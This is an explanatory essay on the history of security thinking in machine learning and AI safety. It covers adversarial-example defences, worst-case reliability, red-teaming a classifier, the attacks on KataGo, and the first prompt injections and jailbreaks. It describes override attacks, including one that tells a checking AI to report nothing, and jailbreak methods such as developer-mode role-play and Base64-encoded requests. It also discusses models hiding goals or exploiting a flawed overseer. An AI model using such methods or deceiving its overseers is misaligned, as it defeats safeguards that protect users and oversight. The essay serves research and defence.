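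*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reported that, despite the linear explanation, there was still no consensus on the cause of adversarial examples or on a solution. One rival hypothesis was that networks learn patterns that help predict the right label but are fragile and make no sense to people. Researchers were still studying adversarial examples when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) appeared, over twelve years after the original discovery.

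### The broken defences of 2018 and 2020

Researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples and usually reported tests in which the defence held. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The defences' developers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven depended on the same flaw, and Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of those and partly defeated the seventh.

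The defences were flawed because they hid the gradient without removing the errors. An attacker who follows a gradient is like a walker in fog who finds the top of a hill by feeling which way the ground slopes. If somebody covers the slope with steps, she may stop because the ground under her feet is flat, even though the hill is still there.

One defence did almost exactly this by replacing each pixel's brightness with a row of digits, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the digits as they are, so the attacker can't tell which way to change it. Athalye and colleagues calculated the direction by using a smooth slope in place of the abrupt steps between one row of digits and the next, then tested the altered picture on the real network. The defence's inventors had reported 50 per cent accuracy under attack, but the new attack reduced it to zero. Combining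 the defence with adversarial training had seemed to raise accuracy to 80 per cent. The true figure was at most 30 per cent, lower than adversarial training achieved alone.

Another defence resized each picture at random and added a border of random width, so that an attacker could not know the network's exact input. Its inventors considered a stronger attack that would cover many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found changes to the pictures that fooled the network on average across the random choices, reducing its accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

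They concluded from these cases that whoever proposes a defence must test it with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete by somebody who knows how it works. Only the stated threat model may limit the attacker. Cryptographers have long judged ciphers similarly, assuming that the enemy knows everything except the key. Athalye and colleagues also refused to credit a defence for making attacks slower, writing that a network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

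The two defences they could not break both used adversarial training. The better one correctly classified only 47 per cent of a set of small photographs under attack. They did not test two other defences that came with mathematical proofs, so their results do not show that every defence of 2018 was ineffective.

By 2020, researchers had largely accepted that defences against adversarial examples should be tested with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the proportion of defences whose inventors ran such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These figures are the best evidence of how far any security standard spread within machine learning, but they cover only research on adversarial examples.

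The standard did not have the effect its supporters had hoped for. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them. In most cases the defended network did no better than an undefended one. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate across the field, but they reported every defence they chose. All but one of the teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks succeeded, and the remaining team did not reply.

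The inventors had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. One of the 13 defences was again designed to hide the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques and usually used simpler attacks than the inventors had, but no single attack worked on every defence. They concluded that nobody could automate the testing, because an attacker had to think about how each defence might fail.

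In 2013, Karnofsky had answered Yudkowsky's complaint by suggesting that a field can catch mistakes its members miss. Research on adversarial examples partly supported both men. People who invented defences missed flaws in them even when explicitly looking, and other researchers found the flaws within a year or two. But researchers can attack an image classifier's defences as often as they like without hurting anyone, which might not be true of a much more capable AI.

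### Stop signs and realistic attackers

Tramèr and colleagues tested each defence against the threat model that its inventors had chosen. Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues had already questioned such threat models in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They complained that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

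Under the usual rules of adversarial example research, the attacker starts with a picture chosen at random and may change it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent papers that followed these rules, but could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker would have to follow them. For example, somebody who illegally streams a boxing match may crop the picture or film a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will notice but won't mind, because they want to watch the fight.

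The most popular motivating example was a stop sign with subtle alterations that would fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in storms, so the car needs to cope with a missing sign even if nobody attacks.

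They then described an even simpler attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the network makes an ordinary mistake. Many defences make this attack easier because they increase the network's error rate on unaltered pictures. If a defence raises that rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the attacker needs an average of 10 attempts instead of 20.

To show how narrow the usual rules were, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for a network that reads handwritten digits. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it under those rules. Gilmer and colleagues kept the digits readable but did not try to hide their changes. When the attacker could change the background freely, the network got every digit wrong. An attacker who drew a straight line across the picture in a random direction typically needed about six attempts to cause a mistake, and did not need to know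 anything about the network.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors, who thought that a classifier that makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. He replied that it matters more whether an attacker can find the mistakes easily and repeat them. The changes his fast method produces are a tiny share of all possible changes, but they work reliably on most undefended networks.

He therefore wanted designers to estimate how often attackers would be present. In one comparison, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. A defence that loses 1 percentage point of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains 13 on attacked ones breaks even at about the same rate, 1 in 14. Cahalan had made a similar point in a 2008 comment under Schneier's essay.

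The complaint about unrealistic attackers applies less to research whose purpose is not security. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that people might study small changes to inputs to understand how networks learn. They also described adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful when people make it a target. Amodei and colleagues had used the same law to explain why a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain. Goodfellow and his co-authors had originally chosen small changes as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to other failures, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over.

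### Doubts about the analogy with advanced AI

Image classifiers have flaws that a search can find, but they do not make plans or pursue goals. Whether security was a good guide to more capable AI depended on what that AI would be like. In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued about this with Richard Ngo, of OpenAI, and Rohin Shah, of DeepMind, in written conversations that MIRI published. Ngo doubted that an AI able to do valuable scientific research would have to pursue goals in dangerous ways. Yudkowsky thought that a search powerful enough to find world-changing plans would be dangerous in itself. Shah was also more hopeful than Yudkowsky that researchers could solve the problem.

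In a forum discussion, two commenters argued over whether the security mindset was a reason to expect danger or a response to it. The first thought people needed the mindset to see the danger. In this commenter's view, people who lack it assume that an unstoppable AI will do what humans want because humans built it, and they overlook that most possible AIs would destroy what people value and that humanity may get only one attempt at building a safe one.

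The second commenter called this a shallow argument that undersold the real reasons for concern. Those reasons came mostly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's early writing, and included the difficulty of stating exactly what people want. The commenter thought these arguments justify using a security mindset for AI, but that the mindset cannot replace them, and noted that Yudkowsky had wanted to build an advanced AI before he came across such arguments.

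The commenter also gave the example of a security-minded person who does not worry that hackers will read her password in her thoughts, because she has no reason to believe in mind-reading. Similarly, the commenter argued, looking for flaws will not lead someone to expect a superintelligence if they have no other reason to expect one. The first commenter conceded that the security mindset might not reveal the full risk to people who did not know the other arguments, but still thought it a mistake to reason about something as dangerous as nuclear weapons by extrapolating past trends.

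The second commenter had the stronger argument. Schneier's habit helps a designer find how a system could fail, but she first needs a description of the system. People who disagree about what an advanced AI will be able to do, or what goals training will give it, can all have a security mindset and still reach different conclusions. An earlier commenter on Arbital had objected to Yudkowsky's essays for a similar reason.

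Steinhardt took a position between the two camps in his blog series *More Is Different for AI* (2022). He contrasted an engineering approach, which starts from experiments on existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which starts from thought experiments about very advanced ones. He argued that machine learning researchers undervalued the philosophical approach, because larger systems can behave in qualitatively new ways that current trends would not predict. But he also thought that results from present systems were often more informative about future ones than the philosophers expected.

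These opinions came from a small group of people, most of whom already took the risks of advanced AI seriously. They indicate which objections mattered to that group, but not how many machine learning researchers shared its doubts or had ever considered the analogy.

### Safety engineering beyond security

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) again covered attackers and accidents together. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, wrote it with Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break the defences of 2018 and 2020, and with Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both co-written *Concrete Problems*. The paper divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness covered both adversarial examples and rare events that nobody causes on purpose, while systemic safety included using machine learning to improve computer security.

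*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) described this as a wider view of safety than that of Amodei and colleagues, because it included monitoring and the effects of the systems around an AI. The paper also cited a warning by Hendrycks and his co-authors that some methods of ordinary software safety engineering apply to AI, but developers cannot rely on them alone.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika used ideas from hazard analysis and systems safety to examine how research might affect the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Engineers in these older fields look for dangers in a whole organization or process as well as in its individual parts. A chemical plant, for example, may explode because its managers ignored a warning, even if its valves are sound. Hendrycks and Mazeika also asked whether a piece of safety research would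 improve safety more than it improved an AI's general abilities, which researchers could not learn by looking for flaws in one system.

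## Research on worst-case reliability, 2016 to 2023

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who was finishing a doctorate in learning theory, urged alignment researchers to work on problems that looked like computer security. He later ran the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, according to the podcast host Filan (2021). The forum post *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* summarizes his argument that every alignment problem is also a security problem, and vice versa. An AI used in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that stay stable under attack. If an advanced AI could fail disastrously on its own, an attacker would probably cause the same failure on purpose first, so researchers could study it early.

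Equating security with alignment goes too far, because a thief who copies a model's weights creates a security problem even if the model does exactly what its owners intend. But Christiano's point about timing doesn't depend on equating them, and over the next few years he and others tried to develop research on how to keep an AI from ever failing badly.

### Security as the difficulty of finding a bad input

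In October 2016 Christiano proposed measuring an AI's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. He preferred this to measuring the share of such inputs, because if they are hard enough to find, nobody will come across one in practice. He worried that an AI trained to imitate humans, or to win their approval, might pick up their weaknesses and give way to the same tricks and threats that work on people.

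In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano used imaginary copies of himself to separate this problem from ordinary unreliability. Suppose that on one day in a million he wakes up wanting to destroy the world. If three independent copies decide everything by majority vote, the chance that at least two want this on the same day is about 3 in a trillion. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the group, it will persuade ten copies just as easily, and voting won't help. Christiano called the first problem reliability amplification and the second security amplification.

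As a defence, Christiano proposed dividing each input among many copies of an AI so that no copy had to look at all of it. He imagined an AI that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy could handle the word "solitaire" while others worked out what the sentence meant without seeing the words together. An attacker would then have to get the group itself to produce the phrase. Christiano wanted each round of this defence to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Ten doublings would make an attack 1,024 times as hard, whereas adding the original difficulty ten times would make it only 11 times as hard.

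Arguments were a harder case because, although copies could check an argument one step at a time, Christiano could not rule out one that wrongly persuades people and still looks sound at every level of checking. Dai had feared something similar in 2012, when he imagined an AI sending him a convincing but mistaken piece of philosophy. Christiano later added a note that his way of dividing the work could not succeed by itself. Some years afterwards, a reader searched LessWrong for either idea and found a single passing mention in the previous three years.

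### Average loss and worst-case loss

Machine learning usually aims at good performance on average. If f is a model, L(f, x) is the harm or error it causes on input x, and D is the mixture of inputs used in training, then ordinary training tries to make the average loss small:

average loss = E[L(f, x)], with x drawn from D.

Worst-case reliability requires a limit, τ, that the loss never exceeds on any possible input:

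max L(f, x) ≤ τ, over every possible x.

Suppose one bookkeeping program makes a £1 mistake on every invoice. Another handles all but one in a million invoices perfectly, but loses £100,000 on that one. The second program loses an average of 10p per invoice, so it is ten times better by the usual measure, but its worst loss is 100,000 times larger. A company should buy the second program unless a £100,000 loss would bankrupt it.

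The average also depends on D. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that a guarantee about average behaviour holds only while the AI keeps receiving the same mixture of inputs as in training. If customers start sending the second program more of the invoices it mishandles, its average gets worse even though the program has not changed. The worst-case limit would still hold because it covers every input.

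In February 2018 Christiano wrote that the difficulty of achieving good worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons aligning AI systems built with existing methods might prove impossible. He made the task more manageable by setting aside what he called benign failures, in which an AI is merely incompetent. In a malign failure, the AI applies its intelligence to doing something actively bad. A delivery robot fails benignly if it drops a parcel and malignly if it steals the parcel and forges a signature. Christiano wanted a model that would never produce an output that a more intelligent overseer would call catastrophic.

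He discussed three ways to achieve this. One was adversarial training, for which he had suggested a red team, a group whose job is to make a system fail. The red team would test the AI in a simulated environment and try to invent a believable situation in which the AI did something disastrous. If the team succeeded, developers would train the AI on that situation and send it back for more testing.

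Christiano saw that testers would run out of time. He supposed that finding the Nth kind of failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The sixteenth would take about 18 hours and the thirtieth about 34 years. But a billion copies of the AI running at once in the real world would accumulate 34 years of experience in about a second.

Another approach was verification, or proving mathematically that no bad input exists. *Parallels* repeats a claim by Christine Peterson and her co-authors that such a proof protects a system however intelligent the attacker is, much as Szabo had argued about ciphers. But somebody has to define precisely what counts as bad. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition, since developers would need it only to check the AI, not to run it. One reader doubted that this would be practical, because the proof might require consulting the definition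 far more often than training required consulting the model.

Christiano also hoped that researchers could examine a model's internal reasoning. He imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always do the work, so tests reveal nothing wrong, but an alien who could read their minds would learn that they do it only because they expect to die otherwise. Christiano thought that if a model became intelligent only because intelligence was useful in training, any intelligence it could use against people must also have been active in training, where researchers could look for it.

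He warned against simply training away each problem that such an inspection revealed. After many rounds of this, developers might have removed the failures they could understand and left only the ones they couldn't. He thought they should treat even one potential catastrophe found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

The reader who had questioned the cost of verification welcomed research on all three methods but saw little reason to expect a strong argument that any of them had caught every problem. In March 2019, DeepMind (2019) offered machine learning developers a similar list of adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification.

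### Finding rare failures with fewer trials

A developer who cannot rule out failures may still want to know how often they happen. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, started with the example of a company that considers one crash bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its car crashes less than once every 100 million miles, the company must drive it at least that far. A fleet of 100 cars, each covering 1,000 miles a day, would need nearly three years.

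Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to test an AI in situations where it was likely to fail. They trained a second program to predict the AI's chance of failure from the starting conditions. To find a failure, they drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions and ran the AI only on the one with the highest predicted risk. If the AI didn't fail, they drew another batch.

A program cannot learn to predict an AI's failures without seeing some, and a well-trained AI hardly ever fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records of the same AI from earlier in its training, when it failed much more often. The method works only if the finished AI's failures resemble its earlier ones.

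They tried the method on a simulated racing car that had to avoid walls and a simulated human body that had to stay standing. The table gives the median results for five separately trained versions of each.

| | Random runs per failure found | Directed runs per failure found | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing body | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

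The standing body had trained on fewer than 300,000 runs. If it falls once in 110,000 runs, a tester who tries as many random runs as were used in training still has a more than 6 per cent chance of never seeing a fall. Testers usually have fewer runs than that, and would very often conclude that it never falls.

A simpler approach was to retry every situation in which the AI had failed during training. This often beat random testing, but it found no failures in one version of the standing body, because the AI had learned to handle those situations while still failing in others.

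Uesato and colleagues also used the predictions to estimate how often failures happen. Counting failures directly would give too high a rate, because the tester has deliberately chosen dangerous situations. She corrects for this with importance sampling, which gives each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ Wₜ × Cₜ, where Wₜ = p(xₜ) / q(xₜ).

Here n is the number of runs, and Cₜ is 1 if run t ended in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight Wₜ compares p, how often the starting condition xₜ comes up naturally, with q, how often the tester chose it.

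Suppose 1 per cent of racetracks have a hairpin bend, and a car crashes in one in 1,000 runs on those tracks and never crashes elsewhere. Its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester who makes 20,000 runs on randomly chosen tracks will probably see no crash. If she instead makes half of her runs on hairpin tracks, she can expect 10 crashes. She has chosen those tracks 50 times as often as they occur, so each crash counts as one fiftieth of a crash. The estimated rate is 10/50 divided by 20,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

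A tester who runs only the riskiest tracks will miss crashes elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate of the crash rate is most precise when each situation's share of the tests is proportional to how common it is multiplied by the square root of its risk. If two tracks are equally common and one is four times as dangerous as the other, the more dangerous track should get twice as many runs.

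Their method needed 750 runs to estimate the car's true failure rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. For the standing body, their method needed 15,000 runs and random testing needed 510,000. They also compared 50 versions of the standing body taken from different points in its training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

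If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous situation as safe, the tester will seldom try it, and her estimate of the failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggested running random tests alongside the directed ones, which at most doubles the number of runs. They also used only starting conditions that the AI might ordinarily meet, so their figures are failure rates under known conditions, not worst-case limits. For an attacker who can choose the conditions, the standing body's rate of one fall in 110,000 runs matters much less than the 33 runs a good search needs to find a fall.

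### Failures that testers cannot stage

The tester in these experiments could put the car on any track, but some situations that might make an advanced AI misbehave can't be created in advance. For example, an AI might behave well until it reads the prime factors of a particular enormous number, because it takes them as proof that computing has advanced far enough for it to be safe from its developers. Testers can't check how it responds to the factors if nobody knows them.

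Evan Hubinger took up this problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which developed an idea of Christiano's. He used "inner alignment" to mean getting a model that does some planning of its own to pursue the goal it was trained for. Like Yudkowsky, he thought training for one goal could produce a model that pursued another, even if the training penalized bad behaviour.

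In the relaxed version of adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe, not produce, an input that causes a failure, for example "a message containing the factors of this number". An overseer then estimates the chance that such an input will occur and the chance that the model will behave unacceptably if it does. Training penalizes the model according to the product of the two. If the chance of such a message is 1 in 1,000 and the model would misbehave in half of those cases, the penalty reflects a risk of 1 in 2,000.

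The overseer can make the second estimate only by understanding how the model works, since it cannot run the model on an input that doesn't exist. Hubinger therefore thought that success depended on progress in transparency. He wanted to separate a model into its picture of the world, its method of searching for plans and its objective. A reader who summarized the post agreed that an adversary would need to see inside the model, but was less sure that researchers had to separate it in this way. By the end of 2020 Hubinger had included relaxed adversarial training in several designs for advanced AI systems. It remained a proposal because nobody could yet understand a large model well enough to make the estimates.

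### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested ordinary adversarial training on a language model. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguished settings where one bad action could be catastrophic from settings where no single action is catastrophic and good average behaviour is enough. They wanted a harmless task that resembled the first kind.

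Ziegler and colleagues gave a language model a few sentences of fan fiction and had it write the next one. They treated any continuation in which somebody got hurt as a catastrophe. A second model, the injury classifier, scored each continuation for the risk that it described an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the continuation and the first model generated another. Anthropic later used filters of this general kind, called Constitutional Classifiers, against jailbreaks.

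A simulator can detect when a racing car hits a wall, but no simple program can determine what counts as a failure in a story, as episode 17 of the podcast AXRP (2022) discussed. A character may bleed to death without the word "blood" appearing, and a character who "dies laughing" is unharmed. People therefore had to judge the examples.

People also carried out most of the attacks. Contractors tried to write passages in which someone got hurt but which the classifier rated as safe. Some used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Ziegler and colleagues added the successful attacks to the training data, retrained the classifier, and measured how long contractors took to fool the new version.

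| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors working by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Contractors using the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Ziegler and colleagues could set a very strict threshold for the filter without making the stories noticeably worse, because the first model could usually produce another continuation. Even before adversarial training, the filter reduced the share of continuations of ordinary stories that described an injury from about 2.4 per cent to about 0.003 per cent, near the limit of what the team could measure.

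A commenter on LessWrong thought adversarial training had not substantially increased robustness, having hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that nobody could fool the classifier without help. Several doublings might add up to a safety guarantee, but the first was probably the easiest. Redwood would have needed between eleven and twelve more doublings to raise the time needed to fool the classifier from 44 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours.

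Redwood came to agree with much of this. It added a note to its original announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results, and published a more sober account later in 2022. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as anybody could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Injuries still appeared in randomly chosen continuations, adversarial training had not made these rarer, and some of the remaining failures were glaring. But the team did not think its results ruled out the method, since better training choices might have produced a better classifier.

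Redwood attacked its classifier throughout the project and published how long it took to break, but it drew the wrong conclusion from those times, which were clearly short. The experiment is the clearest test of Christiano's proposal from this period, and it shows how far one serious attempt got on a task much easier than preventing a real catastrophe.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano had meanwhile moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, which applied worst-case thinking to ideas not yet ready for an experiment. In December 2021 he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published ARC's report on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal the information it contains.

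"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's defences and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the image looks normal, even though the AI may know the diamond is gone. The owners want to train a reporter, an extra part of the AI that answers the question "Is the diamond still there?"

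The owners can train the reporter only on cases in which they already know the answer. One possible reporter translates what the AI knows into plain language. Another reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. If the owners train on 10,000 cases in which the cameras were accurate, both reporters answer all 10,000 correctly. Their answers first differ when a thief tampers with a camera, and by then the owners cannot tell which reporter they have trained.

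ARC looked for a solution by having researchers play two roles. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker then describes a world in which the AI develops in some plausible way, the builder follows the proposed method exactly, and the owners still get the wrong reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely. The builder revises the method until it covers the new case, and the breaker tries again.

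For example, the builder may propose to penalize complicated reporters, hoping that honest translation is simpler than imitating a person. The breaker answers that the AI may think about the world so differently from people that translating its knowledge takes more computation than predicting what a person would say. The penalty would then favour the reporter that imitates a person.

ARC routinely tried to break its own ideas, as cryptographers do, and could discard a bad one in an afternoon without training anything. A cryptographer can demonstrate an attack on a real message, but ARC's breaker needs only a coherent story of how a proposal could fail, so the method may reject proposals that would work on every AI people actually build. ARC accepted this drawback because it did not want safety to depend on guesses about how future models would think.

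In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, but no entry solved the problem.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Some people expected robustness to improve by itself as AI became more capable. The board game Go was a favourable case for this view, because the best programs were far better than any human and had learned by playing against an opponent that was always trying to beat them.

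In November 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues announced that they had trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. Their program learned what worked by playing KataGo over and over, instead of playing itself as Go programs usually do. It became so specialized at beating KataGo that human amateurs could beat it.

The first attacker trained against the Go program KataGo won its early games by a technicality. It got KataGo to pass when KataGo was clearly ahead but had not yet removed some hopeless enemy stones, which counted against KataGo under the computer scoring rules. Go players objected that this was not a real victory. Wang and colleagues then made KataGo immune to the trick and trained a new attacker, which won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

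The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The same strategy worked against other strong Go programs that the attacker had never played. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

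This attack was the clearest evidence yet that a system can be far better than any human on average and still lose to a simple plan that somebody has searched for. Unlike the altered photographs that had fooled image classifiers, it used only legal moves, and a person could understand it.

The flaw proved difficult to repair. KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested a version trained this way, then tried two other defences. In one, they trained attackers and defenders against each other for several rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the original type caused the flaw. They trained a new attacker against each finished defence, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended.

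| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 91% |
| Several rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the attacks researchers already knew about, but none stopped a new attacker, and most new attackers had found other versions of the ring. The defended programs had learned to recognize particular rings but not the general danger. Christiano's red team would have the same problem if each correction covered only the situation that prompted it.

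*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR AI, the nonprofit where several of the Go researchers worked, considered what flaws like KataGo's meant for alignment. Many alignment proposals use a helper AI to train or check the main AI. If the helper has such a flaw, the main AI may find it.

FAR AI thought the main AI was most likely to exploit a weakness in the helper when it is trained to score well on the helper's judgement, since training then searches for whatever earns a good score. Exploitation is also more likely if the main AI understands its own situation or has plenty of computing power to search for a weakness. The danger is smaller when the main AI gains nothing by changing the helper's output, as when the helper only inspects the finished model for signs of an unwanted goal. This claim is more precise than saying that any flawed overseer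 is useless, and it suggests that designers may be able to reduce the danger by limiting how hard the main AI searches.

### Estimating the probability of failures nobody has seen

By 2024 few researchers expected to remove every bad input from a large model, and some returned to asking how often the remaining ones would matter. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024), at ARC, tried to estimate the probability that a small language model would produce a particular rare word when reading text from a known source. They chose words with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, which were too low to measure with the number of samples they allowed.

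One of their methods was importance sampling, as in the DeepMind experiments. The other did not need an example of the model producing the word. The researchers recorded numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs, fitted a curve to them, and used the curve to calculate how often the numbers would reach the level at which the model produces the word.

Suppose the relevant number follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the model produces the word when the number is at least six standard deviations above the mean. The probability is then about 1 in a billion, and a researcher can estimate it from a few thousand samples that never came close to that level. But if very high values are more common than the bell curve implies, the estimate may be much too low.

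Both methods did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton were still interested in the other method because researchers cannot deliberately produce some failures. Adversarial training can correct a failure only after somebody finds an input that causes it. If researchers could estimate the chance of a failure without finding such an input, they could train the model to reduce that chance, which was close to what Hubinger had wanted.

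Erik Jones and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied the same gap between testing and use in larger models. A developer may try thousands of questions before releasing a model that will receive billions. The researchers calculated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if that answer never appeared, then tracked how the highest probability rose as they tested more questions.

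In a simplified case, the riskiest of 100 questions might produce a harmful answer once in 10 million attempts, the riskiest of 1,000 once in a million, and the riskiest of 10,000 once in 100,000. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10 million questions will produce one about once in 100 attempts. Jones and colleagues found real patterns regular enough to forecast models' behaviour on up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing actions that would give the model more power.

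Such a forecast helps a developer judge whether a model that passed a small trial will cause harm at full scale. It assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as earlier ones, which is reasonable for ordinary customers but not for someone who keeps rewording a request to get a harmful answer.

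## Jailbreaks and prompt injection after 2022

Attacks on image classifiers had usually required some knowledge of machine learning, but anyone who could type could attack a language model. From late 2022 many people did, some out of curiosity and some to get answers that developers had tried to block. These attackers were real rather than hypothetical, and their target was the AI itself.

### The naming of prompt injection

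In 2022 OpenAI sold access to its language model GPT-3. Other companies built products on it by writing instructions, adding whatever a customer typed, and sending the combined text to the model. On 11 September Riley Goodside showed that the added text could override the instructions. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside's request warned that the text might contain a trick.

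The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in the name that a visitor types. An attacker can type a "name" that ends the command early and adds another, which could delete every customer's record. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, in which the website sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately, so the database never reads the name as part of the command.

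Willison hoped that language models would accept instructions and data separately in the same way, though he did not know whether anyone could build this. A reader told him that one version of GPT-3 already took them separately, but the attack still worked on it. Goodside suggested putting the customer's text in quotation marks, and somebody soon found a way around that too. Others proposed asking a second AI to look for attacks. Marco Buono answered with an attack that also told the second AI to report that nothing was wrong, and the second AI complied.

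On 15 September a recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. People soon got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Felten might have called this a harmless failure. Such attacks would matter more once companies gave language models access to email and files.

Willison (2022) wrote the following day, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable defense against prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to separate instructions from data in existing language models.

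### ChatGPT and the first jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the chatbot to refuse harmful or offensive requests. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.

Within days of ChatGPT's release, users were sharing ways around its refusals. Some told it to play a character who had no rules, or to pretend it was in a developer mode. In December, Scott Alexander collected examples on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. ChatGPT explained how to hot-wire a car when the user wrote the request in a computer encoding, and it wrote stories it otherwise refused to write when the request looked like a command to run a program.

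Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap, but they often have different victims. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants a forbidden answer. In prompt injection, the attacker may be someone who wrote a web page or email that an innocent user asks the model to read. This attacker often has to hide the attack, while a user jailbreaking their own chatbot does not.

### Two proposed causes

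Jacob Steinhardt, who had questioned Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013, co-wrote one of the first systematic explanations of jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced them to how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

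One proposed cause of jailbreaks is competing objectives. An attacker words a harmful request so that refusing it would conflict with something else the model has learned. For example, the attacker may ask for an answer that opens with cheerful agreement. The model follows that instruction because it looks harmless. In ordinary writing, a refusal rarely comes straight after cheerful agreement, so the model is then likely to answer the request.

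Wei and colleagues found the same conflict in the goal of an RLHF method on which OpenAI had based GPT-4. In simplified form, training tries to make this total as large as possible:

R − β × D − γ × L.

Here R is how highly people would rate the model's answers, D is how far its behaviour has moved from that of the original text predictor, and L is its error in predicting ordinary text. The developers choose β and γ to set how much D and L count. Suppose β and γ are both 1. If learning to refuse some unusual request would raise R by 2 but raise D and L by 1.5 each, the total would fall by 1, so training would not favour the refusal.

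The other cause is mismatched generalization, in which the model's abilities extend to situations its safety training did not cover. For example, a large model learns from internet text to read Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Its safety training probably contained no requests in Base64, so it can interpret such a request but has not been trained to refuse it.

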